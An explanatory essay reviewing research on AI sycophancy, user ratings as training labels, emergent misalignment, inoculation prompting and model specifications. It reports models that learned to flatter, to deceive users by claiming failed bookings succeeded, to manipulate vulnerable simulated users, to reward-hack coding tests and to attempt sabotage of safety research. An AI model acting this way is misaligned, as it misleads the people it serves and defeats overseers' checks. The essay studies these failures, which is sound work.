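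Whether approval did harm also depends on whether the participant was right. Reddit users had condemned the behaviour in the imagined conflicts, so there is at least some reason to think an apology was due. Nobody made that judgement about the real conflicts, and the researchers had looked for ambiguous ones. Suppose one participant left a friend out of a party from spite and another did it because the friend had threatened a guest. "You did nothing wrong" misleads the first and is good advice for the second, who might be worse off if a chatbot talked them into apologizing. Both might rate the reply highly, and the developer couldn't tell from the ratings which participant the reply had helped.

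The experiments measured intentions a few minutes after the advice. They don't show whether anyone in the live chats later apologized or lost a friend.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI explained in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

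According to the longer account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.5 lower than a frank one on the main signal but 1 higher on user ratings, and let $w$ be the share of the total weight that goes to ratings. The flattering reply gets the higher total score if

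$$w \times 1 > (1-w)\times 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Training favours the frank reply at a weight of 30% and the flattering one at 40%, even though neither signal has changed and users may like flattery no more than before. These weights are invented, and OpenAI didn't publish its real ones.

OpenAI's standard pre-release evaluations of the update looked good, though none specifically measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable results and released the update.

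The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's written instructions that night and began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about a day.

In this episode, user approval probably helped make the model sycophantic during training and then hid the problem during testing, because the same preference for agreeable answers affected both. Its role in testing is better documented. OpenAI called its explanation of what went wrong in training an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. Experiments that train models on simulated user ratings can isolate the effect of the ratings, which this episode can't.

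In its first account, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help where people come to regret what an assistant told them. It would help less with the schoolboy, who could stay satisfied all year with an assistant that writes his essays. In its second account, OpenAI promised to let testers' concerns block a release even when the numbers look good, which is more useful for cases like his.

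### A search of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for harm in 1.5 million ordinary conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, or makes their value judgements or actions less true to their own values.

The researchers could rarely apply this definition directly, because a transcript seldom reveals what a person really values. One of their examples is someone who wants to protect a forest and has an assistant write a public comment about it. The comment is disempowering only if it misstates the person's view. So they mostly labelled the *potential* for disempowerment instead:

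- *Reality distortion*: the assistant could lead someone to false beliefs, for instance by confirming that the government is following them.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a partner messages that the assistant wrote.

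Sharma and colleagues point out that a visit to a doctor also has the potential to disempower the patient, because the doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. Whether it does depends on what the doctor does. A label for potential is easier to apply than "helping" or "exploiting" because the labeler doesn't have to decide whether the person was actually disempowered.

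One version of Claude discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The more capable version also looked for signs that disempowerment had really happened, such as users acting on false beliefs or expressing regret about their actions.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer, at 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. The researchers found none for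 value judgements in this sample.

These rates are rough. In a validation check, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Small errors also matter more when rates are this low. Wrongly flagging one ordinary conversation in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%. The figures for actual disempowerment could also be too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

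The search would also miss much of the harm in the learning experiments. Under their definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. The search might not flag a case where a student asks for an algebra solution and gets one.

### How ratings changed after people acted

For a separate analysis, Sharma and colleagues took more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of positive ratings in flagged conversations with the average for all rated ones:

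| Kind of distortion | Potential only needs to be present | Signs that it actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | above average | above average |
| Value judgements | above average | well below average |
| Actions | above average | well below average |

People liked conversations in which they handed over their decisions, but rated them low when such a decision had gone wrong. Some immediately regretted sending a partner or relative a message written by Claude, and one of the researchers' summaries includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

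Part of this drop comes from the method. The researchers identified actual distortion of actions and value judgements partly from expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. The result therefore doesn't show how often people change their minds after acting on advice. Someone who sent a message and was happy with it might not be counted as a case.

The ratings for false beliefs are more worrying. A conversation could show signs that distortion had happened even if the user had no regrets. Most of the people involved continued to believe the false claim, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. They still rated the conversations highly, presumably because they thought Claude had helped them discover the truth.

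Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favours disempowering responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such responses, had a version of Claude produce 32 responses to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Picking from more responses made little difference to how often the chosen one was disempowering, so this reward model neither favoured disempowering responses, as users apparently did, nor penalised them. Because the prompts were artificial, the result may not hold for ordinary use.

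### What experiments and usage records can each show

The experiments can identify causes because researchers assigned the assistants at random. If GPT Base students did worse in the exam, it wasn't because weaker students had chosen it. But the experiments were short, from a single sitting in Cheng's and Shen's studies to four weeks in Fang's, and participants were following researchers' instructions. The experiments therefore can't measure how often people use assistants in harmful ways outside a study.

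Usage records show what people actually do, on a scale no experiment can match, but not what would have happened otherwise. Someone who ended a relationship after Claude called their partner abusive might have ended it anyway, or might have been right to end it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same gap in research on skills. Controlled studies can measure whether people are gaining a skill, but not across everyone who uses AI. The records that do cover everyone show people using skills they already have, not learning new ones.

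We also can't combine the two studies by simply multiplying an effect from the experiment by a frequency from the records. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people felt they were in the right after approval or disapproval, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which people might lose touch with reality or their own values. A conversation could easily fit one category and not the other.

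*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice linked to AI use was associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those connected to teams for two elite international contests. The researchers suggest that contests that ban AI select people who use it to supplement their practice rather than replace it. They point out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI but gain different amounts of skill. But the study is observational, and people who practise differently probably differ in other ways too.

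### Can immediate approval count as evidence of help?

A thumbs-up is evidence that an assistant helped only if people are more likely to give one when it helped than when it harmed. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{helped}\mid\text{approved})}{P(\text{harmed}\mid\text{approved})} = \frac{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{helped})}{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{harmed})}\times\frac{P(\text{helped})}{P(\text{harmed})}$$

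Suppose half of a set of conversations helped the user and half did harm. If the users wanted code and ran it before rating, perhaps 80% approve when it works and 20% when it doesn't. A thumbs-up then raises the chance that the assistant helped from 50% to 80%. If the users wanted advice about a quarrel, perhaps 60% approve of advice that helps them and 70% approve of flattery that harms them. A thumbs-up then lowers the chance that the assistant helped from 50% to about 46%.

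I've made these numbers up, but the studies give reasons to expect both cases.

 

Users can check some kinds of help immediately, for example by running a program or seeing whether a translation makes sense. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Approval is much weaker evidence of help when the benefit comes later, as it does with learning, or when the user wants a particular answer to be true, as in a quarrel. In Cheng's experiments, people preferred the replies that made them less willing to make amends, so a developer who labelled the preferred reply "helping" would often be wrong when the user was at fault.

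Asking users for the rating later would solve part of the problem. Someone who regrets sending a message can report it a week afterwards, and the developer can then label the original advice as harmful. But delayed ratings would still miss harm that users never discover, as with those who still believed the conspiracies that Claude had confirmed. Delayed ratings also don't show how a student would have done without a chatbot, which requires a comparison group like the one in Bastani's experiment.

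## Training experiments: what models learn from acts whose meaning depends on context

To find out what a model learns when the right label depends on context, researchers have to choose the training data themselves and then vary the context in testing. Cheng's experiments and OpenAI's sycophantic update can't show this.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small, already safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model answered simulated users, and a second language model produced the ratings. The researchers then trained the first model to give more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

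| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | support for something harmful the user wanted to do | to encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | not mentioning that the booking had failed | to claim that it had succeeded |
| Advice about trying something risky | the user trying it and enjoying it at first | to leave out the bad consequences |
| Political questions | agreement | to agree even with extreme views |

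Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Every simulated user in these runs rewarded it, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy, because many real people would rate a difficult truth more highly. So the researchers split the therapy users into a "gameable" group, who rewarded encouragement, and everyone else, who rewarded good advice. The model received a short description of each user, which implied either that the person was gullible or too reliant on the chatbot, or that they made their own decisions.

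The model learned to encourage gameable users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were gameable. It also did so when the descriptions of users differed but didn't mention gullibility.

The descriptions matter because they let the model tell gameable users from everyone else. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement +1 and frank advice −1, and everyone else does the reverse. A model that can't tell users apart does best by being frank with everyone, which averages 0.96. If it can tell them apart, it can average 1 by encouraging only the gameable 2%. In the Pell Grant example, a reward model neglected a minority because it lacked their context, whereas here the ratings train the model to use that context against the minority. Adding context fixes a label only if the label is right within each context, and a gameable user's thumbs-up is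 the wrong label for whether the response helped.

### Why averages and filters missed the harm

If 2% of users are gameable and the model encourages all of them and nobody else, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will contain about 20 harmful replies, and a test without gameable users will contain none. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored no worse than the original.

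The researchers then tried two remedies. One, mixing in safety training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy was working.

The other remedy was to have a more capable model, GPT-4o mini, check conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried a plain instruction to spot harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and training against the flagged replies instead of discarding them. These filters often helped, but none was clearly the best. They failed in two different ways:

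- In therapy and political conversations, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies. The model still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that got through.
- In booking and advice conversations, the filter often missed the harm. It did stop the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

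Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying to gameable and non-gameable versions of the same user. The model almost always justified the harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A judge who labelled aims by reading this reasoning would often have chosen "helping". Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence of either aim.

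The main limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers designed the simulated ratings to reward harm, so we can't infer from the experiments how many real users would give such ratings. They found similar effects in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which training on human judgements led models to mislead their judges about factual and coding questions. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) later showed that ordinary users can spread false information through a model by giving it a small amount of malicious feedback.

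### The same code, requested for a class

In Williams's experiments, the model learned the behaviour that the ratings rewarded. Training can also produce harmful behaviour that appears nowhere in the data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with code containing security flaws, without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then gave dangerous medical advice, praised Nazis and lied about facts. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad behaviour to broad ones *emergent misalignment*.

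Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that 20% of GPT-4o's answers in the original work were misaligned, rising to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets. One contained secure code. The other contained the same flawed code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither dataset produced the broad misbehaviour.

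The assistant's replies were identical in the two insecure datasets, so the difference must come from the requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that flawed code is easier to explain without assuming bad intentions when someone asked for it to show students than when they asked for working code. These replies were demonstrations for the model to imitate, not ratings, but a similar lesson applies to labels, since what a model learns from an approved act depends on the request that came with it.

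### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Two teams turned this observation into a training method called *inoculation prompting*. The developer includes an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When every training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, it still learned to use capitals fairly often, but answered in English when the instruction was removed.

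Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general habits. Suppose the model is choosing between Spanish and English, and $p$ is the probability it gives to Spanish. The training penalty is $-\ln p$, as for the reward model earlier, and the push towards Spanish is the rate at which that penalty falls as the score gap $z$ between the two languages grows:

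$$p = \sigma(z), \qquad -\frac{d}{dz}\big(-\ln p\big) = 1-p$$

To use made-up numbers, if the model gives Spanish a 1% chance without the instruction, the push is 0.99. When the instruction raises the chance to 90%, the push falls to 0.10. The model already produces Spanish when told to, so it has little to learn about Spanish from the example.

Tan and colleagues found some support for this. An instruction worked against emergent misalignment only if it described the unwanted behaviour. A similarly worded instruction without that description had no effect. After they taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" also worked as an inoculation. A similar instruction about Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

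The method also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and answers expressing unusual tastes in art and music. A single instruction, which called the assistant malicious, worked for all three. The models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so it had limited only what else they learned from that code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four other settings. In the one closest to "helping", the user proposed an answer to a maths problem and the model praised and confirmed it. The user's answer was always correct in training, so confirming it was always right, but the small Gemma model they trained also learned to confirm wrong answers. This sycophancy decreased with most training instructions that said the user was correct or told the model to behave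 as if they were.

A developer could have good labels for every example and still train a model to flatter people, because the examples leave out the fact that makes agreement right. Stating that fact in an instruction helped, but changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing instructions that bring out the unwanted behaviour in the model before training. In four tests, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it worked, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, no instruction made the untrained model cheat on coding problems, so this method could not be used to choose between them, although some worked anyway. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often fail to bring out harmful behaviour, perhaps because models refuse harmful requests.

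The developer also has to know in advance which behaviour to inoculate against. Wichers's team tested six models, and the method made two of them more likely to misbehave when asked to.

### Permission to cheat on a test

The most practical use so far is against *reward hacking*, getting a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a model may write a program that passes its tests but doesn't solve the problem. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in the coding tasks the company uses for reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other ways, such as attempting to sabotage safety research.

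Dubiński and colleagues report that when the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but their broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has begun using this method to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with being a bad character, and that permission breaks the association. Similarly, a student who looks up answers in an open-book exam isn't being dishonest, though the same act would be dishonest in a closed-book exam.

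Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result outside Anthropic. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would fail. By the end, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Of these, the models trained without permission to cheat became more misaligned, while those trained with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

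Jose and Stastny then tried giving the permission before the coding tasks, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed to accept this, speaking well of reward hacking, defending the view in debates, and approving of its own cheating. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had received no permission. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misalignment measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without permission.

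The documents did work when they taught a new association. A model trained on documents saying that reward hackers favour judging acts by their consequences gave more answers of that kind after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents, at least in this quantity, can add an association more easily than they can override one from the original training. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or more specific set of documents might work better. For now, their result supports attaching the context to each example rather than teaching it beforehand as a general principle. It also shows that a developer can't tell whether the context has worked from the model's stated beliefs alone.

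Other attempts have had mixed results. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated on nearly every task when given the training instruction and almost never without it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK's AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation when they repeated Anthropic's experiment with openly available models. They say it is hard to conclude much from this, because their models showed little misalignment to begin with and the margins of error were wide.

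### When the training context comes back

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such methods remove emergent misalignment or only confine it to certain contexts. They asked trained models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and usually collected 100 answers to each. They then changed the questions or the model's instructions to resemble the training data. They used a model to judge which answers were misaligned.

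| Model and training data | Ordinary questions | Resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: recipes, 20% of them poisoned fish dishes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | near 0% | 7.1% |

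In the recipe experiment, every fish recipe contained poison and every other recipe was safe. The model learned that context mattered, but it generalised well beyond poisoned fish recipes and gave misaligned answers to questions about the maritime industry and fishing trips.

The last row qualifies the original finding about code for a class. Models from seven training runs of GPT-4.1 looked safe on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers when the question came with a note about preparing class materials. The note had no such effect on models trained on secure code. With the note, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at a rate of only 0.3%, so the result depends on the model.

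Inoculation left similar traces. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those answers. With inoculation, the rate was at most 1% in most runs, but it rose to nearly 100% when the researchers restored the training instruction. In some runs, the model also called itself Hitler when given an instruction with the opposite meaning. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and the behaviour returned only with instructions very close to it.

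Inoculation may be safer in Anthropic's training because its models learn from their own replies and write out their reasoning first. To test the effect of learning from one's own replies, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. With the training instruction restored, 21.6% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned if another model had written the training replies, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. To test the effect of reasoning, they trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's replies. Including written reasoning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning accounts for only part of this drop, because the rate was 6.3% when they deleted it from the same replies.

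These were small experiments that used supervised training rather than full reinforcement learning, but MacDiarmid and colleagues saw a related problem in Anthropic's own training. Ordinary safety training removed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that instructions tend to bring the behaviour back when they put the model in an internal state similar to the one produced by the training instruction. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording did, though the evidence is correlational.

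Researchers are also trying to sharpen the boundary. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculating instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted behaviour, and gives clean examples a variety of other instructions, including some that negate it. It reports that this narrows the range of instructions that bring the behaviour back. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labelling each training example by how strong its evaluation was, so that a model can learn how judgements change as evaluation improves. Its experiments are deliberately small, but a developer could label examples the same way to distinguish a thumbs-up given on the spot from one given a month later.

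### Does stating the context repair the label?

These experiments show that context can determine what an act suggests about the assistant that performs it. Writing flawed code for someone who asked for it doesn't suggest malice, and confirming a correct answer doesn't suggest flattery. Models trained with that context usually behaved better on ordinary questions than models trained on the same replies without it. The effect depends partly on what the instructions mean, since instructions that didn't mention the unwanted behaviour failed to prevent it.

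But if a few words can change what a model learns this much, slightly wrong words may teach it something the developer didn't intend. Changing one verb weakened an inoculation against sycophancy, and an instruction with the opposite meaning sometimes brought back the behaviour it should have ruled out. These models did learn some function of the act and the context, $f(a, c)$, but not always the intended one. I think the evidence supports stating the context, but not assuming that the model has understood it.

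The label "exploiting" has to be right about what happened to the user, so it also matters whether the stated context is true. In Wichers's maths problems the user really was correct. In most of the other experiments, the researchers rewrote the request to fit a bad reply, and the method still worked. Suppose a developer has thousands of conversations in which an assistant pressured lonely users into buying things, and adds a line to each saying the user had asked for a demonstration of sales pressure. Training on them might not make a model broadly manipulative, because inoculation changes what the model learns about the assistant's character, but the original users were still exploited.

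In the essay example, a developer could train on finished essays with a true note that the user needs only the text, and on guiding questions with a true note that the user needs practice. The developer should test the assistant not only with those two notes but also with requests that mention both a museum and a teacher, requests that reverse the training notes in nearly the same words, and requests with no note. Dubiński's results suggest that a model could pass the ordinary tests and still write the schoolboy's essay because his request sounded like the museum writer's.

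## Specifications that make the label depend on context

Developers can't attach a true note about the user to every conversation, so they also write general guidance on how an assistant should behave in different situations. Human or AI judges can then label a response by checking it against that guidance. Examples of such guidance include OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026.

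Telling the assistant only to be helpful and safe would leave most cases undecided. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that the meaning of those words depends heavily on context and value judgements. A more intelligent model can solve harder maths problems, but intelligence alone doesn't determine which ethical trade-offs it should make. The assistant also sees only the current conversation, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what they will do with the answer.

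### Reliance that the user would endorse

In its constitution, Anthropic asks whether users would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on the assistant. The museum writer probably would, since she doesn't want to practise writing essays. The schoolboy is glad to have his essay tonight, but he might not endorse a year of them if he knew how relying on them was affecting his writing.

This test improves on a thumbs-up because it depends on what the user would think with more information and time. It also covers harm that the user never discovers. But a judge needs to know what the user cares about, which the user may reveal in passing, and how relying on the assistant will affect it. Nobody can observe that effect in a single conversation, so the judge has to estimate it from studies like Bastani's.

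The verdict can also depend on the kind of reflection the judge imagines. Suppose the boy plans to become an electrician and considers essays a waste of time. At sixteen he would endorse his reliance after careful thought, but at thirty, writing to a court about an unpaid invoice, he might not. Reliance can also lead people to endorse it. Some users in Sharma's study still believed the conspiracies Claude had confirmed, and would presumably have approved of relying on it.

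Many people send the same message, so under Anthropic's other test the assistant should consider everyone who might plausibly have sent it and choose the response that works best as a policy for all of them. In the earlier example, a finished essay is worth +1 to 80% of users and −10 to the rest. This test favours teaching in that case, whereas training on users' own choices favoured the essay.

To apply it, the assistant needs to know who sends each message, and that can change in response to the policy itself. Suppose 15 of the 20 students in every 100 users mention a teacher. The assistant teaches those 15. The remaining requests come from 80 people who need only the text and 5 students, so writing the essay is worth

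$$\frac{80 \times 1 - 5 \times 10}{85} \approx +0.35$$

on average, and the assistant should write it. Once students notice that the word "teacher" gets them a lesson, perhaps five more leave it out. The same message now comes from 80 people who need the text and 10 students, and the average falls to about −0.22. Writing the essay has gone from the better policy to the worse one because the students learned how the assistant works.

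### Who decides what helps

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority. *Root* rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System instructions, also from OpenAI, rank next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on its models, and then instructions from users. *Guidelines* rank lowest, and even a contextual cue can override them. For example, a user who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

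One of OpenAI's examples resembles the schoolboy's case. A developer tells the assistant that it is tutoring a 14- or 15-year-old in algebra and should give hints, not solutions. The student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the assistant to keep tutoring because the developer's instruction outranks the student's. If the same student sent the same problem to an assistant without the developer's instruction, a full solution could be the right response.

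The ranking determines who decides what helps the student, which is easier to establish than what actually helps him. But the developer could be wrong or have other interests. A homework app's developer might earn more if students got finished answers, and could write its instructions accordingly.

OpenAI asks the assistant to consider the user's interests directly. The assistant may politely push back when a request conflicts with the user's best interests, as far as it can reasonably infer them, while respecting the user's final decision. OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who doesn't agree with everything. In the 2026 account, OpenAI lists avoiding sycophancy among its defaults, along with honesty and objectivity. This default still has to allow for a user who wants encouragement before a job interview rather than another critique.

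If the assistant knew nothing about the user, it would probably write the requested essay. OpenAI tells it to assume that people have the goals of an average, reasonable person and to avoid unnecessary questions. It should also assume that they have a weak preference for self-actualization. That might justify adding a tip about how the essay's argument works, but a weak preference probably wouldn't justify withholding the essay.

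OpenAI is stricter about its own interests. A root rule bars the assistant from pursuing revenue or sales for OpenAI as a goal. In the rule's example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan for light coding and email help. The assistant should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough. OpenAI has also committed to optimizing responses for the user's benefit over revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone still has to judge which time is "non-beneficial", because an hour of guided algebra and an hour of flattery add the same amount to time on site.

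In October 2025, OpenAI added another root section, on companionship, which prohibits the assistant from forming a relationship with a user that undermines the user's capacity or desire for relationships with other people. Whether a relationship does this depends on the user's life outside the conversation. For example, practising a difficult phone call with a chatbot could help someone ring his brother or give him a reason to put it off.

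### Finding out who is a student

OpenAI has since tried to supply some of the context that the essay request leaves out. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. One of the commitments behind them is to treat teenagers neither condescendingly nor as adults, as OpenAI explained at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of the product that uses several signals to decide when to teach:

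| Signal | Who supplies it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age | the user | a sixteen-year-old says he is twenty |
| Estimated age | OpenAI's system | an adult at evening classes gets no reminder to do her own work |
| Signs of taking a shortcut on an assignment | the conversation | the boy says the essay is for a website |
| Study hours, when study mode is on by default | the teenager or a parent | he does his homework at another time |

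The last column lists possible failures, not ones OpenAI has reported. When the system detects a likely shortcut, it redirects the teenager to study mode. That is a reasonable response to an uncertain signal, because a wrongly flagged sixteen-year-old who runs a local history website loses some time, while a schoolboy who was taking a shortcut gets to practise. OpenAI says its early evaluation of tools like study mode found promising gains in student performance, but the announcement gives no figures.

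A good specification doesn't guarantee good behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) turned statements from the published guidance of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts and used language models to judge the responses of 16 models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% compliance, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation and on giving regulated advice, such as legal or medical. That model is now old, and OpenAI reports that its newer models comply more often on the company's own tests, presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). A small part of that improvement comes from testing older models against rules written after their release.

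Tests like these measure whether a model follows the document, so a model would pass by writing an essay that harms the schoolboy if the document told it to. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model can give the right responses in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, as the models in Dubiński's experiments did.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

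A locksmith and a burglar could both ask how to open a lock without its key. An assistant trained to refuse bad requests has to guess which of them is asking, then either answer in full or decline. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a different kind of training, in which the reward falls in proportion to the severity of any danger in the answer and rises with how much the answer helps, whether directly or by pointing to a safer option.

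Here is a simplified version with invented numbers, in which the reward is helpfulness minus danger:

| Response | Helpfulness | Danger | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions for opening the lock | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| How such locks work, and how to find a locksmith | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle response wins without anyone having to work out who sent the request.

The researchers compared GPT-5, which OpenAI trained in this way, with its earlier model o3, which learned to refuse. They also ran controlled experiments, which matter because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. The new training made answers safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, made the remaining failures less severe, and substantially increased helpfulness. In September 2025, OpenAI changed the Model Spec's guidance on refusals to match. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious.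 It doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

Judging only the answer works for the lock because the instructions are dangerous whoever reads them. It doesn't work for the essay, because a thousand accurate words on the First World War contain nothing dangerous, so the schoolboy's essay would get full marks. A developer could add a penalty for lost practice, but the museum writer's identical essay would then get the same penalty. When the harm comes from something the user stops doing, judging only the answer again produces a label that stays the same across contexts.

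### Rubrics, and what agreement between raters shows

A rubric written for a single prompt can include considerations that a general rule would miss. For the essay request, a rubric might award 4 points for accuracy, 2 for a clear argument and 2 for the right length. A finished essay could earn all 8. Guiding questions would earn only the 4 for accuracy. If the rubric also offers $w$ points for getting the user to build the argument, the questions win when

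$$4 + w > 8 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w > 4$$

The rubric's author has to choose $w$, and the right choice depends on who is asking. If the author has only the prompt, they know as little about the context as the contractor who picked between two responses. But $w$ is written down as a number, so someone else can question it. A developer could also write two rubrics, one for each kind of user, but the assistant would still have to work out which one applied.

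Benchmarks for manipulative design face a similar problem. A *dark pattern* is a design that steers people into acting against their own interests for a company's benefit, such as a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel. *DarkBench* (2025), which tests language models for dark patterns, cautions that its choice of patterns, definitions and prompts may reflect its creators' perspectives, including assumptions about users that other people might not accept.

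High agreement between raters would not remove this concern. It can also look better than it is when the behaviour is uncommon. Suppose two raters each flag 10% of replies as manipulative. If they flagged replies at random, they would still agree on 82% of them, because both would usually leave a reply unflagged. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

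$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

So raters who agree on 90% of the replies have covered less than half the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

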